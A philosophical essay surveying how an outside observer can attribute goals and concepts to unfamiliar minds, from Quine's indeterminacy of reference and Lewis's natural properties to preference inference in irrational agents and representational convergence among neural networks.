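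Sensitivity to wording counts against some attributions more than others. A chatbot whose travel advice depends on word order may still say that Paris is in France however anyone asks. An observer could reasonably attribute the belief about Paris to it without attributing a preference for trains. People also have some firm views and others that depend on how a question is put.

### From goals to the concepts in them

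The walker's turn south gave the observer good evidence that it was heading for a particular square, but she still doesn't know how it thinks of that square, if it thinks at all. If the square has food on it and is also the warmest place on the grid, "it wants the food" and "it wants to be warm" predict the same moves. If she moves the food and the walker follows it, she can rule out warmth, but the walker may be following the food's smell or colour. She can test these one at a time, but she can't test an alternative that hasn't occurred to her, and the walker may make distinctions that she doesn't.

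Finding out whether the goal has parts is harder still. Evans required that a concept be able to recur in other thoughts, and an observer can look for something like this in behaviour. Suppose the 25 marked squares form a block of five rows and five columns, and the observer directs the walker to a square by showing a coloured light for the row and playing a tone for the column. She teaches it only nine of the 25 signals, those with a red light or the lowest tone, and then tries the other sixteen. If the walker had learned nine unrelated signals, it would have to guess which square each new one meant. If it goes straight to the right square all sixteen times, the best explanation is that it uses the colour and the tone separately and can combine them in new ways.

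This would be real evidence about the structure of what the walker represents, but only a start. The walker might use the colour to decide which row to go to, or how far from the north wall to stop. Both would produce the same behaviour until someone moved the wall. Success with signals also would not show that the walker could use the same parts for anything else, such as remembering which row had food in it yesterday. We usually assume that a person who can do one of these things can do the other. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* suggests that the uneven abilities of current AI models reveal aspects of human thought that earlier work mostly overlooked, and that may be essential to what we mean by "concept".

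## How much the outside facts leave undetermined

An observer can tell whether the walker wants food or warmth by moving the food, because the two attributions predict different journeys. Quine described attributions that he thought no experiment could separate. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist is trying to learn an untranslated language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the animal, and a rabbit stage, a short slice of the rabbit's life. Anyone who points at one of these points at the others too, so pointing can't show which one the word applies to.

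She could instead point to the rabbit's ear, then to its tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The speaker says yes, which seems to rule out rabbit parts, since an ear isn't a tail. But she also had to translate the words for "is the same as". If they mean "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker would say yes even if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. Counting doesn't help either, because the word she took for "two" might mean "from two animals". According to *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008), Quine claims that we can choose any of these schemes without much effect on which sentences count as true.

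Some phrases make the adjustments awkward. Suppose the speakers refuse to call a brown rabbit with a white tail a "white gavagai". If "gavagai" means a rabbit part, their word for "white" can't simply mean white, since this rabbit has a white part. The linguist might translate it as "part of a white animal" instead. But the speakers also call this rabbit's tail white, and it isn't part of a white animal. She would need one translation of "white" with "gavagai" and another with "tail".

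Gareth Evans and Crispin Wright argued that, under certain conditions, a simpler structure is evidence that a theory of meaning is true. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, rejects their arguments and offers a deviant scheme that he considers as simple in structure as the ordinary one. If he is right, the awkwardness over "white" counts against one rival translation but not against others.

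As Nimtz (2005) explains, Quine concluded that there is no fact about which things the word applies to. This is easy to mistake for a claim about the limits of our knowledge. Quine called it the inscrutability of reference, but later said that "indeterminacy" would have been a better word.

### Changing what every word refers to

Quine had a more general argument, which Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls his favourite. A proxy function pairs each object with exactly one other thing, its proxy, and no two objects share a proxy. A course handout, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), uses the function that pairs each object with the rest of the world. Interpreted this way, "Harry" refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to whatever remains of the world without a given tall thing. "Harry is tall" is true on this interpretation exactly when it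 is true on the usual one.

Hilary Putnam used a version in which the objects swap places. Imagine a world that contains only a cat called Tibs, a dog called Rex and a goldfish called Goldie. The cat is asleep and the other two are awake. The cat and the dog are furry.

| Word | Usual reference | Shuffled reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibs" | The cat | The dog |
| "Rex" | The dog | The goldfish |
| "Goldie" | The goldfish | The cat |
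| "is asleep" | The cat | The dog |
| "is furry" | The cat and the dog | The dog and the goldfish |

Every word now refers to something different. But "Tibs is asleep" is still true, because "Tibs" now refers to the dog and "is asleep" now applies to it. "Rex is furry" is still true, now about the goldfish, and "Goldie is furry" is still false, now about the cat. The other three simple sentences keep their truth values too.

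Longer sentences also keep their truth values. The truth of "Tibs is asleep and Rex is furry" depends only on the truth of its parts. "Exactly two things are furry" is true on both interpretations, and so is "everything asleep is furry". If the language had a word for chasing, we would shuffle the pairs of chaser and chased in the same way.

The table describes one moment. Suppose the dog falls asleep as well, so that "Rex is asleep" becomes true. If "is asleep" simply meant *is that dog* under the shuffled interpretation, the sentence would now be false under that interpretation, because "Rex" would refer to the goldfish. An observer who saw speakers accept the sentence would have evidence against this interpretation, which matched the usual one only in the cases she had seen so far.

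Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, sets out a better version that turns the shuffle into a rule. The dog stands in for the cat, the goldfish for the dog, and the cat for the goldfish. "Is asleep" applies to a thing if the animal it stands in for is asleep. When the dog falls asleep, "is asleep" starts to apply to the goldfish, and "Rex is asleep" becomes true on both interpretations. The two interpretations now agree whatever the animals do. A small gap remains, because the rule fails if the cat exists but the dog doesn't. Williams notes that choosing stand-ins that exist in any case, such as numbers, could avoid this.

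Choosing between these two interpretations could never improve anyone's predictions. An interpretation that fits only the cases so far is much riskier, because it may fail on the next one. Pruss (2018) gives an intermediate example in *World shuffling and quantifiers*. He shuffles possible worlds but leaves the actual world in place. The new interpretation makes the same sentences true as the usual one, but the two may differ on what *would* have been true if the dog had stayed awake. Rerunning a neural network on a different picture of the dog could often reveal such a difference.

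### Whether the difference is like a difference of scale

Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate and thought this was harmless. He compared it to measuring temperature. Water freezes at 0°C and at 32°F, but nobody concludes that its freezing point is indeterminate. Preferences work the same way. If Lewis's interpreter doubled the values she gave to getting wet, staying dry and carrying an umbrella, then added 5 to each, she would still make the same predictions about when Karl takes his umbrella.

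An interpreter who uses the shuffled scheme for a whole language is like someone who uses Fahrenheit throughout. She will go wrong only if she mixes the shuffled scheme with the usual one. For example, if she takes "Tibs" to refer to the dog but leaves "is asleep" with its usual meaning, she will take "Tibs is asleep" to mean that the dog is asleep.

The comparison works well for whole thoughts but less well for concepts, because most people think that "Tibs" refers to the cat, whereas nobody thinks that a temperature has one true number. Davidson's official answer was that each speaker speaks many languages at once, one for each scheme of reference. Williams asks what could make the word refer to the cat in one of these languages and to something else in another, when every fact about the speaker is the same. He thinks a follower of Davidson might do better to say that a theory of reference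 can be useful without being true, so two theories can both be useful even if they contradict each other.

Anyone who accepts this solution can still say that a speaker believes the cat is asleep, but has to treat talk of one part of the belief referring to the cat as just a convenient way of speaking. That is a serious drawback for an observer who wants to know which concepts a mind uses.

Living among the speakers wouldn't help, because the two schemes agree about every sentence that anyone could accept or reject. McDowell could answer that a person who speaks the language doesn't choose between schemes, but simply thinks about the cat. That is a fair description, but it doesn't give her any evidence that the outsider lacks. Indeterminacy also doesn't threaten Lewis's assumption that two physically identical people must have the same beliefs. Byrne points out that if it is indeterminate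 whether one of them has a certain belief, it is indeterminate for the other too.

### Simplicity and natural properties

*The Price of Inscrutability* separates the two premises behind this argument. The first is that many assignments of reference give the right results for whole sentences, which the paper treats as a technical matter open to proof. The second, more controversial premise is that nothing else constrains what words refer to. Anyone who wants "Tibs" to refer only to the cat therefore has to find a further constraint.

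Simplicity is an obvious way to choose between the usual theory and the shuffled one, but Williams shows that which theory is shorter depends on the interpreter's vocabulary. In ordinary English, "applies to things that are asleep" is shorter than "applies to things that stand in for something asleep". But suppose an interpreter introduced the verb "to dorm", meaning to stand in for something asleep. They could then say that "is asleep" applies to things that dorm, and the shuffled theory would look just as short as the usual one.

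Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, argued that nature favours some vocabularies over others. He was replying to a more ambitious argument of Putnam's. Suppose someone in the three-animal world believes that only Goldie is furry. She is wrong, but an interpreter could make her right by letting "is furry" apply only to whatever "Goldie" refers to. Nearly any consistent set of beliefs can be made true in this way, as long as the world contains enough things. If an interpreter aimed only to make people's beliefs true, nobody could ever be mistaken. According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam thought such unconstrained reference was an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory might be false of the world.

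Putnam treated any proposed constraint on reference as one more sentence for the interpreter to make true. If a philosopher said that "cat" must refer to whatever causes people to use the word, the interpreter could make that sentence true by finding something suitable for "causes" to refer to. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, not just make a statement of it true. Under this constraint, "cat" must refer to whatever actually causes people to use the word, regardless of what the interpreter assigns to "causes".

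Lewis's own constraint concerns the things referred to. Most collections of things are a jumble, like his example of an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Other collections reflect real similarities, and he calls these more "eligible" for reference. The most eligible are basic physical properties such as mass and charge. Cats are less eligible because defining them in terms of physics would take a long chain of definitions, and a jumble is less eligible still because it would take a far longer one. Other things being equal, the correct interpretation gives words the most eligible referents overall.

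This deals with "dorm", because the things that stand in for sleeping things don't need to have anything in common. Lewis discusses language here, but he says it would be better to start with people's attitudes, and he expects the same problem to arise there. His constraint would therefore apply to a bee as well as to a speaker. It would also help someone who works from the outside, because on Lewis's view, real similarity is a fact about the world that physicists can discover without asking the thinker.

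Lewis's appeal to natural properties doesn't settle the case of the rabbit. In a footnote, he concedes that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible as referents than rabbits, if at all. The appeal may not settle what SmartCredit's scores mean either, since neither creditworthiness nor the opinion of past assessors is obviously a better match for real divisions in nature. Lewis also allows a word to have a less natural referent if there is good reason for it, so an observer can't assume that a mind always uses the most natural of the candidate concepts. Putnam complained that the idea sounded medieval. Lewis answered that physicists already claim to discover these special properties, so physicalists needn't be embarrassed by them.

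### Making the thinker as rational as possible

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), Robert Williams, whose version of the shuffle appears above, explains why a correct interpretation would favour natural properties. He first explains the content of perception and the control of movement by the functions of the states involved. He then holds that the correct interpretation of a creature's beliefs and desires is the one that makes the creature most rational, given what it perceives and does.

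Suppose Sally sees several red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do. Her inference is sensible if her concept is of redness. If her concept is instead of some jumbled property that these balls happen to share, she is reasoning poorly, because she is generalising about a property that explains nothing. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, says the jumbled interpretation is wrong because it makes her less responsive to reasons.

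The philosopher Imogen Dickie raised a difficult case in which a demon with a tennis racquet knocks the balls about as it likes and happens to send the red ones upwards. Redness then explains the balls' movements no better than the jumbled property does. Dickie concludes that Williams has no reason to prefer redness, although Sally can obviously still think about the ball in front of her.

Williams replies that a good explanation need not be true. Sally has used a sound method on misleading evidence, so she is justified in believing that red balls turn upwards, and interpreting her as thinking about redness still makes her more rational. To defend this, he has to say that the demon's world is abnormal even for people who have always lived in it, and that we should judge Sally's way of forming beliefs by its reliability in normal worlds. This seems reasonable in Sally's case, but it means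 that what she is thinking depends partly on which worlds count as normal.

The outside facts leave more undetermined when the mind is unfamiliar. Williams says that his predictions about human concepts rely on assumptions about how human minds work and what it is for a human to be rational. To make similar predictions about an alien, we would need an account of its psychological structure and of what is rational for it, or a theory of rationality that presupposes neither. He says these aren't readily available.

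### Splitting behaviour into wants and plans

People who try to work out preferences from behaviour face another kind of indeterminacy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. A reward function says how good each action is in each state, and a planner turns the reward function into a policy. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and π the policy, then

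*p(R) = π*

The observer sees only what the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann make her task as easy as possible by assuming that she knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. She still has to find the planner *p* and the reward function *R*, and she can't assume that the planner is good, because people make systematic mistakes.

Suppose a mouse goes to any cheese it can reach unless the cheese is on a blue dish, and that it was once frightened near a blue dish. A sensible observer would say that the mouse likes cheese and wrongly believes blue dishes are dangerous. The table compares this attribution with four others that also fit everything the mouse would ever do.

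| Attribution | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Cheese is good | Seeks reward, but avoids blue dishes by mistake |
| Indifferent | Everything is worth 0 | Produces the same behaviour for any reward |
| Content | 1 for the move the mouse makes, 0 for any other | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| Contrary | −1 for the move the mouse makes, 0 for any other | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |
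| Sensible, reversed | Cheese is bad | Plans as the sensible mouse would for the opposite reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. The last pair fits the mouse's behavior because its two reversals cancel out. If the mouse did not fear blue dishes and was perfect at getting cheese, its reversed twin would be perfect at getting as little as possible of what the twin wanted.

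An observer can't rule out any reward function, because each one can be combined with a planner that ignores it. Someone who wants to help the mouse should put out cheese if the first attribution is right, but take it away if the last one is. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, her result under some reward function falls short of the best possible by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

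### Why the simplest pair is not the right one

Scientists often choose among competing hypotheses by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Suppose the shortest description of the mouse's policy is 10,000 bits long. For any pair of planner and reward that fits the mouse, applying the planner to the reward produces this policy. A program can do that in a few lines, so no such pair can have a description much shorter than 10,000 bits.

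The degenerate pairs are hardly any longer. To specify the indifferent pair, you write down the policy, add a short instruction to follow it whatever the reward is, and set every reward to 0. This might take 10,050 bits in total. The content and contrary pairs need only a few more instructions, so all three are close to the shortest possible.

The sensible pair also has to specify which of the mouse's moves are mistakes. For a human, it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that this detail makes the sensible pair longer than the degenerate ones, but they offer this as a conjecture, without proof. The claim about the reversed pair is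 more secure. That pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible pair, and an observer who preferred simplicity would have no reason to think that the mouse likes cheese rather than hates it.

These results depend on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stood for the sensible pair, just as they could add "dorm" to English. Lewis's natural properties might rule out some strange languages, but they wouldn't rule out the reversed pair, since avoiding cheese is as natural a goal as seeking it.

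Other ways of measuring simplicity don't do much better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length lets the indifferent pair back in, along with the other two if the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that treats the mouse as indifferent in some situations and content in the rest.

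The result is also a problem for a simple version of Williams's rule. The content mouse always gets the highest possible reward, so if being rational meant only being good at getting what you want, the mouse would be perfectly rational on this interpretation. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same weakness when the observer can assume that a system wants to do whatever it does. To prefer the sensible mouse, an interpreter needs some view about what it makes sense for a mouse to want. Lewis's principle of charity includes such a view, since it requires the interpreter to treat Karl as wanting roughly what he ought to want.

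Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this problem from two more familiar ones. First, we can double all the rewards or add 5 to them without changing which outcomes are better, which is harmless in the way Davidson thought choosing a temperature scale was. Second, an observer may not have seen an agent in enough environments, as when the walker had only gone north. She can fix that by watching it somewhere new. That wouldn't help with the mouse, because all five attributions agree about what the mouse would do anywhere. They still disagree about what would be good for it, so a difference between attributions isn't always harmless, even when they agree about behaviour in every possible case.

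### What the inside can add

The five attributions describe different mechanisms, so an observer might learn more by looking inside the mouse. If a separate part of its brain reacted to blue dishes, she could switch that part off and see whether the mouse then ate from them. The sensible attribution predicts that it would, but the indifferent one gives no reason to expect this.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the point with a poker game. Alice has a full house, a very strong hand that Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites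 in this situation, and both explain why she called.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 per cent, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50 per cent. We could learn from this what she wanted, but only if the variable named "chance of winning" really stood for her chance of winning. Neither the parts of a brain nor SmartCredit's neurons have labels. An observer must first know what some of a system's inner states represent before using them to find out what it wants.

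Comparing two systems might help her identify those states. Calvo Garzon discusses a method by Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell, who compared the distances between patterns of activity in one network with those in another. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that this could provide a sound way of translating between networks. Suppose one network's patterns for cats, dogs and goldfish lie at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from each other, and three patterns in a second network lie at the same distances. Then there is only one way to match them. But if cats and dogs are equally far from goldfish, swapping the patterns for cats and dogs gives an equally good match. Calvo Garzon argues that this measure of similarity allows more than one translation.

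Even a unique match would show only that a state in one network corresponds to a state in the other. If she reassigned what the states refer to in the same way for both networks, the match would be just as good. To decide that the state is about cats, she has to add a theory of what fixes content, for example that a state represents whatever normally causes it, and she can't derive that theory from the network. Lewis's reply to Putnam shows that she is entitled to add it, since the state must actually have the right causes, and reinterpreting the word "cause" wouldn't change which causes it has.

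### Where the missing assumptions come from

People do work out each other's preferences, and they often agree about what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these just by observing behaviour and preferring simple explanations. They call these assumptions *normative*.

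This supports McDowell's claim that a record of what tends to happen can't by itself show what is reasonable. It refutes anyone who hoped to leave out words like "ought" and rely on a general preference for simplicity instead, but it doesn't refute Lewis, because he gave his interpreter a theory of persons already full of such words. It also doesn't show that the interpreter has to share a life with the thinker, since she can apply her own assumptions to evidence gathered from outside.

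The question is whether her assumptions fit the mind she is studying. They probably fit a human stranger, at least roughly, because the two have similar bodies and needs. For the mouse, she can appeal to natural selection. Mice that ate left more offspring than mice that starved, which is a good reason to think that cheese is a reward and blue dishes are a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against relying on this too much, since human goals certainly differ from what evolution selects for. For SmartCredit, she would have to appeal to its training, but if the assessors it learned from were prejudiced, she can't tell from the training whether a low score for Lucie is a mistake.

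## Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

An interpreter of an unfamiliar mind has little basis for guessing what it wants, but she may be better able to guess its concepts. If the world leads any capable learner to the same concepts, a creature that shares no history with her will probably distinguish rain from dry weather and one rabbit from two, and her own concepts would be a good starting point. Otherwise, she may be sorting the creature's behaviour by distinctions it never makes.

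On Lewis's account, natural properties make some concepts better candidates than others for what a thinker means. Whether different thinkers would form those concepts is a separate and partly empirical question.

### Minsky's islands

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) argued that people could converse with intelligent aliens who were willing to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve new, hard problems quickly, as a species must do to build spaceships. Any such species has limited time, space and materials, and Minsky thought these limits would force it to think about objects, causes and goals.

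His argument about objects starts from memory. If a scene has 50 features, there are about a quadrillion ways to pick out some of them. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would never meet the same scene twice, so it could never learn from experience. To learn, a creature has to treat a bundle of features as a single thing that stays the same while its surroundings change.

Minsky also thought that simple ideas are scarce. He and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the simplest possible Turing machines, which are minimal computers that read and write symbols by following a short list of rules. Among the first few thousand, most stopped, erased their input or looped through the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one longer, which Minsky regarded as a seed of counting. He argued that any process similar but not identical to counting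 would be far more complicated, so a mind that evolved by trying simple processes would find counting first.

As a schoolboy, Minsky tried to invent an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus, but every version went wrong. Smaller changes fail too. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would equal 0 and 4 plus 5 would equal 3, so a shepherd who put four sheep in a pen with five others would record three. Minsky concluded that arithmetic is like an island, with no similar system nearby for an alien to find instead.

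This is a good argument about whole numbers, but it is hard to extend to rain or rabbits. Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He accepted that scarcity must fail at some point, because complicated things can have many variations. He also accepted that his reasoning might cover only the early stages of a mind's evolution, and he warned that people are bad at telling which of their concepts are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes very complex machinery in the brain.

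He hoped that scarcity would also stop two people from meaning different things by "green" without noticing, since one meaning would probably be much more complicated and both people would build the simpler one. This may rule out contrived alternatives like "dorm", but it doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse, because an attribution in which the mouse hates cheese is about as simple as one in which it likes cheese.

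### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when one thinker's concepts must be expressible in another's. In the theorem, two thinkers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, but each explains them with a different latent variable, a quantity that a thinker doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Alice wants a guarantee that someone could work out the value of her variable from Bob's, whichever one he uses.

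Suppose a coin has an unknown bias (its chance of landing heads), with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 in the afternoon. An observer who sees 612 heads in the morning should expect about as many in the afternoon, so the two batches are connected. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether a variable meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once you know the variable, either batch tells you nothing more about the other. In symbols, with X₁ and X₂ for the batches and Λ for the variable, *P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)*.
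- Redundancy: you can work out the variable from either batch alone, so you could lose one batch and still recover it.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. The coin's bias very nearly meets both, while two other variables meet only one each.

| Variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Nearly: 1,000 flips fix it to within about 0.03 |
| The full list of the morning's flips | Yes | No: the afternoon's flips don't reveal it |
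| Whether the coin favours heads | No | Nearly: either batch almost always shows it |

The list trivially meets the mediation condition, because once you have it, you can't learn anything new about the afternoon's flips from the morning's. Knowing only that the coin favours heads doesn't meet the condition, because you should still expect more heads in the afternoon after seeing 950 in the morning than after seeing 520.

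According to the theorem, if one variable mediates between the batches and another can be recovered from each batch alone, the first determines the second. This is because the mediating variable must contain all the information the batches share, and anything that can be recovered from each batch alone is shared information.

Suppose Alice thinks about a coin's chance of landing heads, and Bob keeps a list of the morning's flips. Anyone with Bob's list can count 612 heads and estimate that chance at about 0.61. But nobody can reconstruct the list from the chance of heads, so translation is guaranteed only from Bob's concept to Alice's. If Bob instead thought about the coin's chance of landing tails, both would have natural latents, and either could find the other's by subtracting their own from 1.

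Wentworth and Lorell also prove that if Alice's variable mediates between the batches, she has this guarantee only if the variable is a natural latent. Bob is free to use either the morning's list or the afternoon's, so her variable must be recoverable from each.

The theorem still works when its conditions hold only approximately. Suppose Carol notes whether heads or tails was more common in the morning. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who saw only the afternoon's flips would be uncertain about her note by 0.058 bits on average, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, so someone who knew the bias would be uncertain by at most about 0.12 bits. If each batch had been a single flip, seeing the afternoon flip would have left 0.92 bits of uncertainty, since one head makes another only two-thirds likely. Some variables can therefore be recovered only from large bodies of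 evidence.

You can estimate the temperature of a gas from any small region of it and get almost the same answer. Once you know the temperature, studying the molecules in one region gives you almost no further information about those in another some distance away. An alien that could fully explain how such regions are related would therefore have the information needed to work out the temperature, even if it thought in terms of other concepts.

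Rain is more like the fact that the coin favours heads. Either of two neighbouring streets is enough to tell that it is raining, but the streets are also alike in how hard it is raining, which the word "rain" leaves out. Even so, the theorem implies that anyone who could fully explain why the streets resemble each other would have enough information to tell whether it was raining.

However, a mind can have the information without having the concept. The bias can be calculated from Bob's list, but Bob may never have calculated it, and he may have no thoughts that involve it. Wentworth and Lorell expect that limited minds will often represent natural latents directly. The bias is a single number that explains as much as a list of 1,000 flips, so a mind with little memory would do well to store it. They offer this argument, which is close to Minsky's point about economy, as an intuition, without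 proof.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same two parts of the world, though it doesn't require them to communicate, as Davidson's triangle does. Many parts of the world may also have no natural latent.

### Networks that agree with each other

Researchers can check how far separate learners agree by comparing neural networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the reality that produces them.

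A network turns each picture or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and usually gives similar items similar lists. The numbers from two networks can't be compared directly, so Huh and colleagues found each item's closest neighbours in each network and counted how many were the same. Among 78 vision networks, those that succeeded at more of a standard set of visual tasks shared more of these neighbours with each other.

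Huh and colleagues then compared vision networks with language models, giving the vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. In a sample of 1,024 pairs with ten neighbours for each, this means the networks shared about 16% of neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

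"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons why neural networks might converge on the same representations. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The paper also describes an idealised world in which certain learners would all arrive at the same similarities between things. The similarity of two things would be the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than expected by chance. If red and orange occurred together four times as often as expected, their similarity would be log 4.

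To test this, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs. Language models trained on text gave a similar arrangement, and both roughly matched how people perceive colours. But the proof applies only if every kind of observation carries complete information about the world, which real ones don't. A sentence can't convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, for example, nor can a picture convey a belief in free speech. More detailed captions did match their pictures better, as one would expect if missing information was part of the problem.

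### What survived a stricter test

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways similarity scores can rise without any real increase in agreement. On some measures, even unrelated networks get a positive score when the embeddings have many dimensions and the sample is small, so larger networks look more alike. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

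To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the score each time. They then counted only the part of the real score above a threshold that shuffled data would rarely exceed. If the threshold is 0.3 and the real score is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.4 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. On a common measure that compares the whole arrangement of items, it lowered the correlation between agreement and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and agreement no longer rose steadily with size. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The more capable networks agreed more about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues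 named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with networks that process video.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also observes that performance and similarity are linked only under the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so no representation could converge to them. Huh and colleagues could answer that networks converge to a representation *of* those probabilities, but they describe such a representation only for their idealised world.

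### Translation without a dictionary

Measuring agreement by neighbours requires knowing which caption goes with which picture. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked without such pairs. They took two networks that turn passages of text into embeddings and gave a translation program a million embeddings from each. The two sets came from different passages, and the program had no access to the text.

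The program learned to meet several requirements. Its translations had to pass as real embeddings when a second program checked for fakes. An embedding translated into the other network's space and back had to return close to its starting point, and embeddings had to keep their similarities to each other. For one pair of networks, the full method produced translations that were closest to the correct embedding for 91 per cent of texts. Removing any one of these requirements reduced that figure to about zero.

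Jha and colleagues tested the translations on batches of 8,192 new texts. When the two networks were built on different underlying models, the correct embedding was the closest to the translation for 82 to 100 per cent of texts. Random guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 tries. For the same pairs of networks, the program got only 1 to 60 per cent right on medical records, which were unlike its training material. Accuracy ranged from almost zero to 72 per cent when translating to and from a network that had also learned from images. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

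This partly answers Calvo Garzon's worry that the patterns in two networks might match equally well in more than one way. Rival matches are easy to find among three patterns, but they seem rare enough among thousands of texts that a program can find the right match from the structure alone.

Doing this with an alien's messages would be much harder. Both sets of passages came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, so they covered the same subjects in the same proportions, whereas an alien might write mostly about things that people never mention. The method also needs a lot of material. When Jha and colleagues gave it only 10,000 embeddings from one of the networks, it got about 1 per cent right, compared with 81 per cent for 50,000.

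### What a similarity score shows about concepts

Paul Churchland and his critics Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued about comparing concepts across minds throughout the 1990s. Churchland proposed treating a concept as a position in the space of a network's possible activations. Two people would then have similar concepts if their positions were close, even if no two people ever had exactly the same concept.

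Fodor and Lepore objected that closeness between concepts makes sense only within a single space. Suppose a dog produces the activations 0.8 and 0.3 in each of two small networks. These activations look identical, but the first neuron might respond to size in one network and to smell in the other. To match neurons across the networks, we have to know which of them represent the same property. So we would need to know when two minds represent the same thing before we could measure how similar their concepts are.

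Churchland replied in 1998 with Laakso and Cottrell's method, which avoids having to match neurons across networks because it uses only the distances between activation patterns within each network. Recent measures of agreement use the same idea. This answers the objection about matching neurons, but it doesn't establish what the matched patterns are about.

Landau and Keren (2026) press this point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* with what Fodor called the disjunction problem, the same problem of error that the coin detector raised. If a state becomes active for dogs and also for horses in poor light, the correlations alone don't show that its response to the horses is a mistake. Comparing two networks doesn't help, because if both mistake horses in fog for dogs, they will give the foggy pictures similar neighbours, and this shared mistake will raise their similarity score.

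Quine's rabbit example raises the same problem. Every picture of a rabbit is also a picture of undetached rabbit parts, so two networks could agree on every such picture, and their agreement still wouldn't show whether they represent rabbits or undetached rabbit parts.

Landau and Keren recommend finding out what a state does for the network, including which later parts use it and for which tasks. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, a relative of the teleological theories, in which learning can give a state its function. On this theory, if a later part of the network uses the state to choose the word "dog", and training rewarded that choice only for dogs, the network is mistaken about the horse. Once an observer has found her concept of a dog in one network, a similarity score can give her good reason to test it on a second, but to show that either network has the concept,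 she also needs to find out what the state does there.

### Where the networks got their categories

Wentworth and Lorell cite the agreement among networks as evidence that minds converge on the same concepts. They also mention that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must have narrowed down what a new word could refer to before they hear it. But babies have human brains, and most of the networks learned from material that people made.

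A language model learns from text written by people who already use concepts such as dog, debt and wedding. *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined two early language networks and found that they kept a stable distinction between people and other named things, which is unsurprising for networks trained on English text. The networks also made distinctions missing from linguists' standard labels, such as one between large and small numbers, so they didn't simply reproduce those labels.

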